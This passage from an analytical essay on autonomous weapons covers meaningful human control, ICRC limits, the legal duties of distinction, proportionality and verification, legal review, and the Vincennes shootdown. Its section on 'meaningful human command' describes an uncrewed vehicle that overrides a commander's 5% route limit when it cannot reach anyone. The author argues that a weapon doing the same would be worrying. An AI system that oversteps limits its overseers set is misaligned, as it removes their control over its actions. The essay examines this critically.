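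Neither condition requires a person to approve each shot, or even to be watching. The theory allows any number of machines between the person and the effect, and software that is sometimes wrong, as long as people set a reasonable threshold for its reliability. It is therefore less strict than many critics of meaningful human control assume. Its authors admit that it does not guarantee good behaviour, because a system under human control can still serve a wicked purpose.

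### Over the sea and over a town

The frigate's automatic defence can meet both conditions, depending on the details of its rules. With the height limit at 15 m, the system would not fire at the allied jet in the earlier example, as the officers would want. With the limit at 50 m, it might fire, because it responds to the jet's speed, while the officers care about whose aircraft it is. The Phalanx that shot at a falling wreck failed in the same way, because it responded only to movement.

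Tracing may be difficult on the frigate even though the officers who wrote the rule are aboard. They may not understand how their doctrine statements interact, a problem some Aegis operators have reported on their own ships. If so, they may have approved a combination whose effects nobody aboard could predict.

Track 417 is a harder case. If the destroyer fires automatically because the data link labels the aircraft "hostile", it would fire at anything with that label, whatever the aircraft was. An engineer in Florida understood the signal library, a network planner understood the link, and an official understood the guard, but it is hard to name anyone who understood that the three could combine to make a ship fire at a friendly aircraft. Each navy could show that its own equipment passes the test, even though the two navies' equipment fails it when used together.

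Suppose that a commander sends a loitering munition over a town for an hour to find and destroy tanks, and that it never mistakes anything else for a tank. It finds a tank beside a house, and children run out of the house. An officer would probably wait. The munition dives anyway, because it responds to the tank and to nothing else the officer cares about. It would also dive if the crew had just climbed out with their hands up.

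A detector for people nearby would help, but the munition would then need some way to weigh what it detected. A commander can read the test results and understand well how the munition works, but cannot know who will be in the street forty minutes later. People who hold this view therefore say that humans must have real control over the weapon in the circumstances in which it is used.

### The Red Cross limits

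In May 2021, the ICRC turned these concerns into proposed rules. States would ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. Anews reports that the ICRC repeated both demands in November 2026.

States would then restrict all other autonomous weapons with a combination of limits. The table applies these limits to the two examples, assuming the munition's targets are tanks.

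| Limit on | What it is meant to secure | Frigate's defences | Munition over the town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of target, such as only objects that are military by nature | The weapon need not judge whether an ordinary object, such as a house, has become a target | Missiles, meets | Tanks, meets |
| Duration | What the commander knew is still true when the weapon strikes | Short periods of danger, probably meets | One hour, doubtful |
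| Area | The commander can find out what else is there | A few kilometres around the ship, meets | A whole town, fails |
| Scale | A mistake cannot repeat many times before somebody notices | A few interceptors at a time, meets | One munition meets, a hundred may not |
| Situation, such as only where there are no civilians | An error is unlikely to hit civilians | Open sea, meets unless airliners or fishing boats are near | Fails |
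| Supervision | Someone can stop the attack if circumstances change | Crew can switch it off, if there is time | Only while the radio link works |

The ICRC's position sets no maximum number of minutes or square kilometres, and the right limits would depend on the place. Suppose a bus passes a crossroads once every 20 minutes on average, at random times. If an officer looks at a live picture and sees no bus, the chance that none will arrive is about 78% over the next five minutes but only about 5% over the next hour. On an empty desert road, the same officer could reasonably allow much more time.

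A limit on area can prevent many mistakes while missing only a few more targets. In the earlier example of a town, the program marked about 9.5 of the 10 tanks and 20 of the 2,000 other vehicles. Reconnaissance might find that eight of the tanks are in one district with 100 other vehicles. If the munitions search only that district, the program will mark about 7.6 tanks and one other vehicle. The attacker misses about two more tanks but wrongly marks 19 fewer vehicles.

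The limits can offset one another. A longer search can be acceptable if a supervisor has a good link, and a poor link can be acceptable in an empty desert. This flexibility is sensible, but it makes the rules harder to enforce because a state can always say that it complied with the combination as a whole.

An enemy could also exploit a strict rule by parking tanks in towns. That danger already exists whenever one side tries to spare civilians and the other doesn't. The attacker could still use weapons that a person directs to each tank, unless the enemy jams the control link.

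The ban on targeting people has a practical justification apart from dignity. A tank remains a military object, but a soldier who drops a rifle, collapses from a wound or raises both hands may no longer be a lawful target. A weapon would have to recognise that change immediately, even in smoke or darkness, and among people who may not know it is there.

### Is it too vague?

According to Liu and Xu, the United States has criticised meaningful human control as subjective and ambiguous, and they also find that it has no universally accepted definition. Veluwenkamp (2022), a philosopher sympathetic to the concept, wanted to help designers apply the two conditions. *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* begins by trying to clear up an ambiguity in the existing discussion.

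The American complaint would be more persuasive if "appropriate levels of human judgment" were clearer. The law of war also relies on imprecise words, such as "feasible" and "excessive", and armies train people to apply them. But "meaningful" probably settles very little on its own, because a government could approve almost any weapon and call its control meaningful. A treaty could use the word as the general aim and define it through limits like the ICRC's, which an inspector can at least partly check against mission records.

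In 2019 the Dutch legal scholar Merel Ekelhof raised a different objection, arguing that the debate concentrated too much on the person who operates the weapon. A pilot on a planned mission may release a satellite-guided bomb from above the clouds without ever seeing the target. The pilot has hardly any control over such a strike, but analysts have already studied the building, specialists have chosen a bomb and fuze to suit it, others have estimated the likely civilian harm, and a commander has approved the strike. NATO divides this work into six phases, and the flight takes place in the fifth. Ekelhof concluded that control is spread across the whole targeting process, so people who write rules for autonomous weapons should examine that process as well.

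Ekelhof's account is a good answer to the claim that an operator must see every target. It helps less with a weapon that searches for its target. In the kind of mission she describes, many people have studied one particular building, but nobody has studied the particular truck that a searching munition will find in 40 minutes. Planners can still control the area, the duration and the type of target, so her account fits the ICRC's limits quite well.

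Her account is harder to reconcile with the tracing condition, because when many people share control, each may have only a small part of it. In a well-run air campaign, the commander who approves the strike sees the combined results and can question them, but nobody had that role for track 417.

### Command instead of control

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, object that control defeats the purpose of autonomy. They find it paradoxical to build a machine that can act by itself and then restrict it until an operator can supervise everything it does. Constant supervision also requires a constant radio link, which an enemy can jam, and it slows down a machine bought for its speed.

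They would rather apply mission command, which goes back to the nineteenth-century Prussian army and has been adopted by NATO. A commander states an operation's purpose, the desired result, and the acceptable limits and risks, and lets subordinates work out how to do it. Under "meaningful human command", some of those subordinates would be machines. Devitt had introduced the term in 2023 for something closer to a preset, in which a commander would set out in advance what a machine may do in a range of situations. She compared this to the instructions patients write in case they become too ill to decide.

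Hepworth and colleagues illustrate their version with an invented rescue. A commander puts an unconscious soldier on an uncrewed ground vehicle, which offers three routes to a hospital. The commander chooses the partly hidden one and tells the vehicle to report back with a recommendation if a change of route would add more than 5% to the journey. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the only practical detour adds 7%. The vehicle sends a message, which fails to get through, and takes the detour anyway. The commander learns of this partway through and approves. The soldier reaches surgery, and Hepworth and colleagues count the episode as a success because the vehicle served the commander's purpose.

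The reasoning behind the detour would be much more worrying if the vehicle were a weapon. A munition that must stay within one district could lose its link, detect a tank crossing the boundary and follow it into a crowded market because the commander wanted tanks destroyed. The American directive is stricter here, since it would require the munition to stop or get further input.

A human subordinate might also exceed an order, but commanders rely on soldiers to know when a target is not worth the harm. Hepworth and colleagues accept that this kind of mutual trust does not apply to machines, but they are more optimistic about the other principles of mission command. In 2020, Bunker had answered "yes and no" on whether machines could manage shared understanding, the commander's intent, mission orders and disciplined initiative. Hepworth and colleagues change all four answers to yes, with qualifications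 for two. They cite recent advances in AI, but much of their case rests on the fictional rescue.

The objection also depends on a narrow definition of meaningful human control, which Hepworth and colleagues describe as direct oversight of a system's actions with the ability to intervene. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven don't require that. A commander who understood the machine, gave it suitable limits and could rely on it to respond to the right facts would satisfy both of their conditions without supervising it constantly. The disagreement is therefore partly about definitions, but it is also about whether the machine may override a limit when it cannot reach anyone. For weapons, the case for forbidding this seems strong.

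### Killing people who match a description

Some people would still want to ban an autonomous munition that made no recognition errors. Such a munition would kill only enemy soldiers whom the law allows its users to kill, and it would hold fire when they surrendered.

In 2012, Asaro argued that a killing is arbitrary unless somebody has considered the reasons for it and judged them good enough. In his view, software can match a pattern, but it cannot consider what a death means or decide that the pattern should not count in a particular case. So a state that hands the decision to software kills arbitrarily, however accurate the software is. He thought people likewise could not delegate justice to an automatic process.

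Human Rights Watch, which has campaigned for a ban on autonomous weapons since 2012, argues that a machine cannot understand the value of the life it takes and that such weapons reduce people to data points. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven list the Holy See among those who think it wrong in principle to give a machine control over life and death, no matter how advanced it is. Pope Francis told G7 leaders in June 2024 that no machine should ever choose to take a human life.

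Critics reply that killing people with ordinary weapons shows them no more respect. Shells and mines kill whoever happens to be there, and a frightened soldier who fires at movement in a doorway has not considered the value of anyone's life. Even when a sniper thinks carefully about his victim, the victim does not benefit. The German philosopher Dieter Birnbacher has similarly argued that it makes little difference to people under attack whether the weapon is autonomous. If dignity rules out autonomous weapons, it seems to rule out much of war as well.

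Supporters of the dignity argument can accept what the critics say about mines. Most states have banned anti-personnel mines under a 1997 treaty, partly because a mine explodes under anyone, so mines are a precedent for a ban. That precedent has weakened because Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have left the treaty. Supporters can also say that an artillery officer at least chose a place and a time and thought about who was there. The frightened soldier could have hesitated, and his army can blame him for not doing so. Whoever sends a machine, which lacks that ability, has arranged for an attack in which nobody can hesitate.

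The reply about the soldier is the best of these, because it explains why a bad human decision differs from no decision. The reply about artillery is weaker, because a commander who sends a munition against the soldiers in one trench for ten minutes has thought about them as much as most artillery officers would. The dignity argument is therefore most convincing against weapons that search widely and for a long time, and people who worry about control would restrict those weapons anyway.

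The ICRC's ban would cover a munition that targets infantry but not one that targets tanks, although a tank usually has three or four people inside. Supporters can answer that the second munition targets a machine, which the crew can leave, whereas a soldier on foot matches the target description wherever they go. That distinction is probably good enough for a rule, but it doesn't help a crew that has no warning and so can't get out in time.

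The Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow, who favours a ban, argued in 2016 that the moral objection to autonomous weapons depends largely on whether the robot or its commander does the killing. If the robot does, nobody has treated the victim as a fellow human being. If the commander kills and the robot is only a tool, the question is whether using that tool is disrespectful, which Sparrow thought was largely a matter of convention. He believed that an objection based on convention was still enough to support a ban. If he is right, public attitudes have some bearing on the moral question as well as on the politics.

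### What people in nine countries accept

Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, surveyed 1,000 people in each of nine countries between late January and early March 2026. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1, "not at all appropriate", to 7, "completely appropriate". Three uses were non-lethal, such as recommending safe evacuation routes. The other three were finding possible targets for air strikes, suggesting attacks during combat, and controlling a defence system that detects and destroys enemy units "without human intervention". The survey also asked whether people agreed that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control.

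The table gives the average answers to three of the questions.

| Country | AI finds targets for air strikes | System destroys enemy units by itself | Machines should never decide on life and death without human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 4.67 | 3.89 | 6.13 |
| Germany | 4.92 | 4.15 | 6.17 |
| Finland | 4.93 | 4.22 | 6.12 |
| United States | 4.85 | 4.31 | 6.05 |
| France | 5.03 | 4.42 | 6.12 |
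| Italy | 5.04 | 4.65 | 6.14 |
| Spain | 5.22 | 4.87 | 6.09 |
| China | 5.41 | 4.98 | 5.49 |
| Taiwan | 5.38 | 5.06 | 5.71 |

In every country, the fully autonomous system received the lowest rating of the six uses. That supports campaigners who say people dislike this kind of weapon in particular. But only the British average is below the midpoint of the scale, which is 4 (the paper gives it as 3.5).

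The last two columns are hard to reconcile. Americans agreed very strongly that machines should never decide on life and death alone, but on average they rated a machine that does so as slightly more appropriate than not. The wording may explain part of this, because the question described a defence system, which could have made people think of something like the frigate's guns. Jungherr and colleagues expect that people who reject lethal autonomy on principle would have opposed an offensive weapon more strongly. Some people may also accept the principle in general but make exceptions for their own defence.

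For all six uses together, support was 0.45 points higher for each extra point in people's view of AI's benefits to society, and 0.17 points higher for each extra point of willingness to use military force. Principled opposition to lethal autonomy was almost unrelated to support, at −0.01. It was more strongly related to support for the fully autonomous system alone, with a standardised effect of −0.17, but the effect of seeing AI as beneficial was still much larger, at 0.74. These are correlations from a single survey, so they do not show what caused the differences in support.

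People who object to killer robots therefore don't seem to object to software that finds targets for others to attack. That software can still determine who gets hit, as track 417 did. Campaigners who want limits on it would have to make a separate case to the public.

The averages may slightly overstate public acceptance. More than a quarter of the French respondents said they could not assess any of the six uses, compared with about 7% in China and Taiwan. Across the countries, people with stronger principled objections to lethal autonomy were more likely to rate none of the uses, so the averages leave many of them out. The sample also came from online panels and included nobody from Ukraine, Russia or Israel. The survey did not ask separately about weapons that hunt people on foot, which the dignity argument is mainly about.

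## Whether the law on attacks can be satisfied in advance

Whether a commander can lawfully send a munition over a town to look for tanks depends on the duties of distinction, proportionality and precautions, not on surveys. The commander has to meet most of these duties before launch. At noon the commander can study pictures of the streets, read the test results and set the munition's limits. If the munition strikes at 12:50, some of what the commander knew at noon may no longer be true.

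### Telling lawful targets from everything else

An enemy air-defence radar is a military objective by nature, so a commander who approves "hostile radars" as a category can be confident that any real one will still qualify fifty minutes later. But a house qualifies only while it serves a military purpose, such as sheltering soldiers, and even a headquarters can stop being a lawful target when the unit moves out. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) therefore recommends that users restrict autonomous weapons to targets whose legal classification will probably stay the same between activation and strike.

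*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (Texas National Security Review, 2025) is more permissive. It argues that the duty of distinction mainly governs how armed forces use weapons, so a weapon that sometimes hits the wrong thing is not unlawful for that reason alone. An anti-tank weapon might mistake an excavator for a tank, but using it near a building site could still be lawful if destroying the tanks was vital, no more discriminating weapon was available, and the expected civilian harm was not excessive. The commander would therefore need a fair idea of how many excavators were nearby. The argument seems right for most weapons, though Article 51 of Additional Protocol I also forbids attacks with a weapon that nobody can direct at a specific military objective.

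Soldiers are harder to classify in advance than tanks. According to the article, software can already match clothing to an enemy uniform, which helps in a war between regular armies. But medics and chaplains also wear uniforms, and the law protects them. In many civil wars the fighters wear no uniform, and a civilian who joins the fighting is a lawful target only while taking a direct part in it.

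Critics also doubt that a machine could recognise surrender, because it can't read intentions. The paper argues that it doesn't have to, because Article 41 protects a soldier who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender". The soldier therefore has to give a sign, such as dropping the rifle and raising both hands, and software can learn to recognise such signs. This is a good answer to the objection about intentions, but the weapon must still detect the sign in time, and the soldier must know that there is something to surrender to. In 1991, Iraqi troops on Faylaka Island surrendered to an unarmed American drone, and the surrender worked because people were watching the drone's video.

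Article 41 protects anyone who "should be recognized" as incapacitated, and the paper argues that this depends on what the attacker can reasonably know. An unconscious soldier can't signal his condition. An infantryman in a trench can see that the man in front of him has passed out, but a helicopter crew often can't. The paper relies here on the Rendulic rule, named after a German general who laid waste to northern Norway in 1944 because he expected Soviet troops to pursue him. They never did, but an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him on that charge because his belief had been reasonable given the information he had.

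The rule does not fit drones well. A drone hovering ten metres above a trench may record the unconscious man as clearly as the infantryman sees him, but without a video link, nobody sees the picture. If only the commander's own knowledge counted, an army could reduce its legal duties by buying drones without links. That would conflict with Article 57, which requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify their targets, so choosing a drone that shows the commander nothing needs its own justification.

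One solution the article suggests is to limit a weapon to attacking people who are clearly not incapacitated, such as those who are firing. This might work, but the weapon would then ignore most enemy soldiers, including many it could lawfully attack. The ICRC warned in August 2026 that autonomous weapons aimed at people endanger the wounded and the surrendering, and might even break the rule against "no quarter", which forbids a commander to order that there be no survivors. A commander who sends out a weapon that can't accept a surrender has not given that order, but the effect on the people it attacks may be the same.

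### Weighing harm before there is a target

Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, argues that nobody can weigh civilian harm against military advantage without knowing what the actual target is, what it is for, where it is and what surrounds it. In his view, the duty of proportionality therefore arises only once the weapon has selected a target, which for an autonomous weapon always happens after launch.

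One tank may be leading an assault while another of the same model has run out of fuel behind a school. A preset such as "hold fire if more than two people are within 30 metres" applies the same limit to both, although destroying the first would bring a far greater military advantage.

Sari sees three ways to comply. The weapon can send what it has found to a person who makes the comparison, but this takes time and requires a communications link. The weapon can make the comparison itself, but he notes that almost everyone agrees current AI is not capable of this. Or its makers can program it to break off whenever it detects anything civilian nearby. The third option is the least technically demanding, but it makes the weapon much less useful, especially in towns, where there is nearly always a civilian building nearby even when the street is empty.

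A commander could also imagine the worst case that the limits allow, a strike on the least valuable tank in the most crowded spot, and launch only if that strike would be acceptable. The worst case may be mild on a desert road, but over a town it will usually be bad enough to rule out the launch. The lawyer Daniele Amoroso, whom Sari cites, concluded in 2020 that people can settle proportionality at the planning stage only for weapons that fly planned missions and don't loiter.

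### How quickly an approval goes stale

Suppose that civilian vehicles enter the danger area around a tank at random, at an average of two an hour, and that the area is empty when the commander approves the attack. The chance that at least one vehicle has entered after *t* hours is

1 − e^(−2*t*), where e is about 2.718.

This is about 15% after five minutes and 86% after an hour, so the approval weakens with time, as it did with the bus at the crossroads.

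Most vehicles also leave. If each takes six minutes to drive through, only those that entered in the six minutes before the munition strikes can still be there.

| Time since the commander looked | At least one vehicle has entered | At least one is there now, if each takes six minutes to pass | At least one is there now, if they all park |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| 10 minutes | 28% | 18% | 28% |
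| 30 minutes | 63% | 18% | 63% |
| 60 minutes | 86% | 18% | 86% |

With passing traffic, the commander's look at the street is useful for six minutes. After that, the risk is the same as if the commander had never looked and had known only the average traffic. With parked cars, the risk keeps rising.

An 18% risk does not make a strike unlawful by itself. If each vehicle carries three people and the blast would kill them all, the average is 0.6 civilian deaths per strike. Many commanders would accept that to stop a tank in the middle of an assault, but it is much harder to justify for a tank without fuel. The risk also grows with the number of strikes. If four munitions hit four such places at widely spaced times, the chance that at least one hits a civilian vehicle is about 55%.

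Real traffic isn't random. When a market closes or a convoy of families leaves together, the average is a poor guide to how many people are on the road. If someone can check again just before the strike, that would remove most of the risk.

### Verifying one particular object

Sari bases his reading of the duty to verify on the words "the objectives to be attacked" in Article 57, which he takes to mean particular objects rather than categories. Deciding that mobile rocket launchers are military objectives does not establish that the shape on the sensor is a launcher and not a lorry.

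His view has decent support in case law. When the Yugoslav general Pavle Strugar stood trial for the shelling of Dubrovnik's Old Town, the judges looked for credible intelligence about the specific target and found none. An assertion that enemy forces might have been inside the walls was not enough. Israel's Supreme Court has likewise required the army to have thoroughly verified information about the identity and activity of any individual it wants to attack.

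Sari divides verification into four parts and shows who would carry out each with two kinds of weapon. The first is the Harpy, a munition that dives on radars. The second is an imagined version of the Israeli SPICE-250, a guided bomb with learned target recognition. This version would search an area for air-defence vehicles and artillery. In normal use, a pilot assigns each SPICE-250 a target, and its maker, Rafael, lets customers set the rules on whether the bomb may attack something else if it can't find that target.

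| Part of the duty | Harpy | Searching version of the SPICE-250 |
|---|---|---|
| Gather information | Staff study the area before launch, then the weapon listens for radars | Staff study the area before launch, then the weapon's camera looks for vehicles |
| Check how reliable it is | People set how close a match must be, and the weapon applies the setting | The same, but the match is to learned features |
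| Decide that the target is lawful | People, before launch, for hostile radars as a category | People, before launch, for each category |
| Confirm that this object is one | The weapon, from the radar signal that defines the category | The weapon, from the object's appearance, and it must then keep track of the object until it strikes |

In both cases, people complete only the third part before launch. The part left to the Harpy is fairly safe because a hostile radar signal is very nearly what makes the target lawful. The searching bomb identifies targets by their appearance, and looking like a gun carriage is weaker evidence that a target is lawful. If the bomb also updates its learning during the mission, the targets it selects may gradually depart from the category that people approved.

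Governments disagree about how sure an attacker must be that a target is lawful. Norway's military manual requires that it be more likely lawful than not. France and Spain want "reasonable certainty", the United Kingdom tells attackers to hold back if there is substantial doubt, and the United States asks for an honest belief based on more than speculation. Sari thinks no fixed figure can be right, because how sure an attacker must be depends on what is at stake.

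Even the Norwegian standard would rule out some uses. When the tank detector in the earlier example marked a vehicle, it was right about 95% of the time in the desert but only about 32% of the time in the town. A commander who knows those numbers could lawfully rely on the detector in the desert but not in the town, even though the weapon and its threshold are the same in both places.

A preset can fulfil a small part of the duty to cancel or suspend an attack when a problem "becomes apparent". The Harpy can break off its attack if the radar goes silent. But it can't respond to an ambulance that stops beside the radar, and because it has no communications link, the problem never becomes apparent to the crew. A lawyer could argue that the crew have therefore broken no rule. Against this, the ICRC says in a passage Sari quotes that instructions given in advance "will not, on their own, constitute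 sufficient precautions".

### When the attack begins

Much of this dispute depends on what counts as "the attack". Article 49 defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary". This makes clear what the attack is when a soldier fires a rifle, but not when four munitions search for an hour.

Suppose that three of them destroy tanks on an empty road and the fourth destroys a fuel trailer beside a café, killing six people.

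| What counts as an attack | Who must judge, and when | What happens with the fuel trailer |
|---|---|---|
| The whole search | The commander, at launch, for the total | Six deaths weigh against three tanks and a trailer |
| Each strike, starting at activation | The commander, at launch, for every strike that might happen | Six deaths weigh against a trailer, and the commander should not launch if such a strike is foreseeable |
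| Each strike, starting when the weapon picks its target | A person or the machine, after launch, for that target | Six deaths weigh against a trailer, and someone or something must notice the café in time |

Treating the whole search as one attack favours the attacker most, because valuable strikes can offset a bad one. The ICRC rejects this reading and takes the position in the middle row. It reasons that people must make the legal judgements and can make them only before activation, so the attack has to start at activation. It also cites the CCW's Amended Protocol II, a treaty on mines, under which several rules that usually govern attacks apply from the moment someone lays the mine.

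For the frigate, this means that each automatic shot is a separate attack that began when the crew switched on automatic mode. At that moment, the crew must be able to say that any shot the system might fire will be lawful. They probably can on the open sea, if the height limit is well chosen and no fishing boats are nearby.

The lawyer Diego Mauri places the start of an attack after activation, when the weapon releases force against a selected target. Sari doesn't need to settle when an attack starts, but his argument leads to much the same timing, since he thinks the most important duties can't be completed before a target exists. He objects that the ICRC picks activation only because it has already assumed that no machine may make a legal judgement.

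### Whether a machine may do part of the judging

Several writers defend that assumption. Richard Moyes, of the group that coined "meaningful human control", argued in 2016 that letting a machine identify and attack military objectives gives up human agency over the law. The lawyers Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti argued that autonomous weapons are unlawful because attackers must exercise discretion, which an automatic system can't do. The philosopher Sadjad Soltanzadeh (2026) thinks the obstacle is logical. On his account, people can't hand over their obligation to respect the law, so a better machine would make no difference.

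Sari replies that anyone who says this must either let the machine do some of the verifying or accept that every weapon that picks its own target is unlawful, including the Harpy. The second conclusion follows, he argues, if only people may verify a target and the target doesn't exist at launch. Lieblich and Benvenisti accept that conclusion, but the ICRC and most governments don't. Sari adds that Article 57 specifies who has the duty to verify but not what tools they may use, and that a weapon that holds fire below a certain level of confidence does what the law requires in cases of doubt.

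Sari's dilemma is a little too simple. The ICRC could reply that a commander verifies targets well enough in advance if nearly everything that could match the target description is a lawful target. Nobody has seen the particular missile that will approach a frigate, but over open water, approving the description "fast, low, incoming" is close to approving each missile as a target. The same approval is not enough over a town, and Sari is right that some of the verification is then left to the machine.

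Sari argues that, other things being equal, the duty to do "everything feasible" requires a person to be involved in verifying a target if this is feasible and the person would do it more reliably than a machine. Where waiting for a person would destroy the military advantage, he would allow a capable machine to do all of the verification.

At present the two positions probably permit similar weapons. The ICRC wants tight limits on where a weapon is used and what it targets. Sari wants proof that the machine can do its share, and such proof exists mainly for simple targets in uncluttered places. If machines improved, Sari would let a weapon verify targets over a town, while the ICRC would still object that no person had judged the targets.

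### The mine convention of 1907

States regulated a weapon that fires without a person long before the debate about software in weapons. In the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, both navies laid contact mines, many of which broke loose. The Chinese delegate told the Hague Peace Conference of 1907 that drifting mines had since killed five or six hundred of his countrymen, mostly in fishing boats and small coastal vessels.

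The conference adopted Hague Convention VIII, on automatic submarine contact mines. A mine cannot exercise judgement, so the delegates limited how long it could remain dangerous and where navies could lay it. An unanchored mine had to become harmless within an hour after those who laid it lost control of it, and an anchored mine as soon as it broke loose. The convention also required "every possible precaution" for peaceful shipping. Navies had to do their utmost to make anchored mines harmless after a limited time, warn shipping about minefields they no longer watched, and clear their mines after the war.

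Several of these rules had gaps. Navies had to give their warnings only "as soon as military exigencies permit", which left the timing largely to them. The convention forbade mines off an enemy's coast if their sole purpose was to stop merchant ships, so a navy could avoid the ban by claiming another purpose. France and Germany made reservations even to this rule. States without mines of the required kind could keep using their old ones until they had converted them, with no deadline. The convention applied only if every state in the war was a party, and Russia was not, so it did not formally bind anyone in the First World War. It also covered only contact mines, and influence mines soon followed.

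The convention's basic idea has lasted better than its details. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that the United States had broken the humanitarian principles behind the convention by failing to warn shipping about mines in Nicaraguan waters. The one-hour limit is still a useful precedent because it gave navies and inspectors a number to check, which the ICRC's proposed limits on duration do not provide.

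### Legal review in ten days

If the weapon does part of the verifying, someone has to check beforehand whether it can. Much of this checking is done in the legal review. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or buys a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use "in some or all circumstances". The United States is not a party to the Protocol but requires reviews under its own rules.

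Reviewers check whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether it is indiscriminate by nature. To test the last point, the ICRC asks whether users can direct the weapon at a specific military objective and limit its effects in all normal or expected circumstances of use. A reviewer might approve the tank-hunting munition for use in deserts but not in towns. Even when a weapon passes review, the commander must still judge whether a particular attack is lawful.

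This division works well for an ordinary bomb, because the reviewer examines the bomb and the commander examines the target. But no person examines an autonomous weapon's target before the software identifies it. The reviewer therefore has to judge how well the software will recognise objects in places that neither the reviewer nor the commander has seen, and needs error rates for those places as well as a description of the warhead.

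Machine learning makes it harder to satisfy the law in advance. The ICRC thinks a weapon that continues to learn after activation would probably be indiscriminate by nature, because its users couldn't foresee what it would attack. It has a similar concern about swarms whose combined behaviour nobody can predict. A weapon that learns only between missions avoids the first problem, but legal reviews may not keep up with its updates. If engineers release a new version every Monday and a review takes ten days, each review finishes three days after the next version comes out. Small changes may not need a new review, but it is hard to know which changes to a learned program are small without testing them.

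Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo on 28 September 2026 to get counter-drone weapons into use faster. The Pentagon now expects lawyers to complete their reviews of these weapons "generally within 10 days after receipt of necessary information", according to the St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. Components are to share completed reviews so that others can use them. The memo leaves the rules on operational use unchanged.

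Ten days is probably enough to review a net gun, or a system that another service has already reviewed. It is tight for a weapon whose software has to tell an attacking drone from a hobbyist's, especially if the lawyers need to ask for more tests. In *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits*, Vincent (2026) reports that officials must treat delay as an operational risk. Delay can get people killed when drones are attacking a base. But an official who refuses a request must put the reasons in writing and send them to the Pentagon's counter-drone task force, which makes it easier to approve a request than to refuse it.

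The Pentagon issued a corrected version of the guidance dated 5 November. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that the new version removed references to a deputy general counsel who was to help with the reviews, and instead sent completed reviews through the task force's own legal adviser. Vincent doesn't report a change to the ten-day period.

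ExecutiveGov reports that the memo also exempts non-weapon equipment, such as passive sensors, from extensive legal review. This makes sense for a microphone that only warns a guard. But if a sensor's software labels a drone hostile and sends that label to an automatic gun, the sensor has done much of the target verification, and lawyers may have closely reviewed only the gun.

### What the receiving ship has to check

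The destroyer's officers have the same problem with track 417. The law on attacks protects civilians and enemies who are out of the fight, but it does little for a friendly pilot. So suppose this time that the low aircraft with the broken transponder is a civilian survey plane. The frigate's guard passes the track on as "hostile", without the 87% figure or the name of the sensor.

Military manuals are more detailed than Article 57's general duty to take reasonable precautions at sea. According to Sari, the American law of war manual lists a review of the information's accuracy and reliability as the first feasible precaution. Danish guidance calls for several types of information, preferably independent of one another. A label from another ship counts as one piece of information, and receiving the same label by a second route does not add another if both copies came from the same F-35.

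How much more the officers must do depends on how much time they have. An aircraft 100 km away, flying at 200 metres per second, would take more than eight minutes to reach the destroyer. In that time the officers can query its transponder, call it on the civilian emergency frequency and ask the frigate what the label was based on. These checks are feasible, so the officers should make them. If they do everything feasible and still misidentify the aircraft, they have probably not broken the duty, which concerns effort rather than results. Firing on the label alone would probably break it, even if the aircraft turned out to be an enemy.

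When a fast missile is 11 seconds away, the crew can't check anything. The captain has to check earlier, when deciding whether the ship's doctrine statements may treat another navy's label as grounds to fire. The captain would need to know how certain that navy must be before it calls something hostile, how often it has been wrong, and how quickly its corrections arrive. If the other navy won't disclose this, it is hard to see how the captain could have verified anything.

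The frigate's officers don't plan or decide on the destroyer's attack, so the duty in Article 57 falls mainly on the destroyer's officers. That becomes less clear if the frigate's officers know that their ally's guns fire automatically in response to their labels. They could easily help by changing the guard's rules to replace the 87% with a simple grade, such as "probable", instead of deleting it. This would keep the sensor secret and let the destroyer's captain limit automatic fire to labels with a higher grade.

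## Whether a supervising operator really decides

Armed forces often respond to concerns about automatic fire by pointing out that somebody is watching and can stop the machine. A person on the loop usually has what *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* calls a "time-restricted veto". To use it, the person must notice that something is wrong, trust that doubt over what the screen shows, and act before the weapon fires. Otherwise, the person is "ornamental", a term the paper borrows from legal scholars.

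An operator who must approve each shot has more formal power but can still approve a shot for bad reasons, as American crews did in 1988 and 2003.

### The cruiser and the airliner

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. Although the ship had the Aegis combat system, no automatic rule fired the missiles; the captain, Will Rogers, turned a key. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, reconstructed the flight from data tapes, radio recordings and testimony.

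The Vincennes was already fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off. A round had jammed in one of its guns, and the ship turned so hard to aim the other that books and loose equipment fell off the consoles. The airliner left 27 minutes late from an airport that Iranian fighters also used, and flew towards the ship. American crews had standing guidance to label every track from Iran "unknown assumed enemy", so the airliner was presumed hostile before anyone had examined it.

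An operator then queried its transponder. His equipment received replies from a zone that did not move with the aircraft he had selected, and he left the zone over the airport for almost 90 seconds. The investigators thought a military aircraft on the ground there had probably replied, and that unusual atmospheric conditions had carried its signal to the ship. The code in the reply matched one used by Iranian F-14 fighters, so he announced that the aircraft he had selected was an F-14.

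From then on, the crew's beliefs and the ship's data diverged.

| | What the ship's system recorded | What crew members reported or remembered |
|---|---|---|
| Height | Climbing throughout, above 12,000 feet when Rogers fired | Descending, 7,800 feet |
| Speed | About 380 knots | 445 knots |
| Transponder reply | Only a code type that civil and military aircraft share | A military code linked to F-14s |
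| Path | Inside its air corridor, about 3 miles from the centre | Turning into an attack position |

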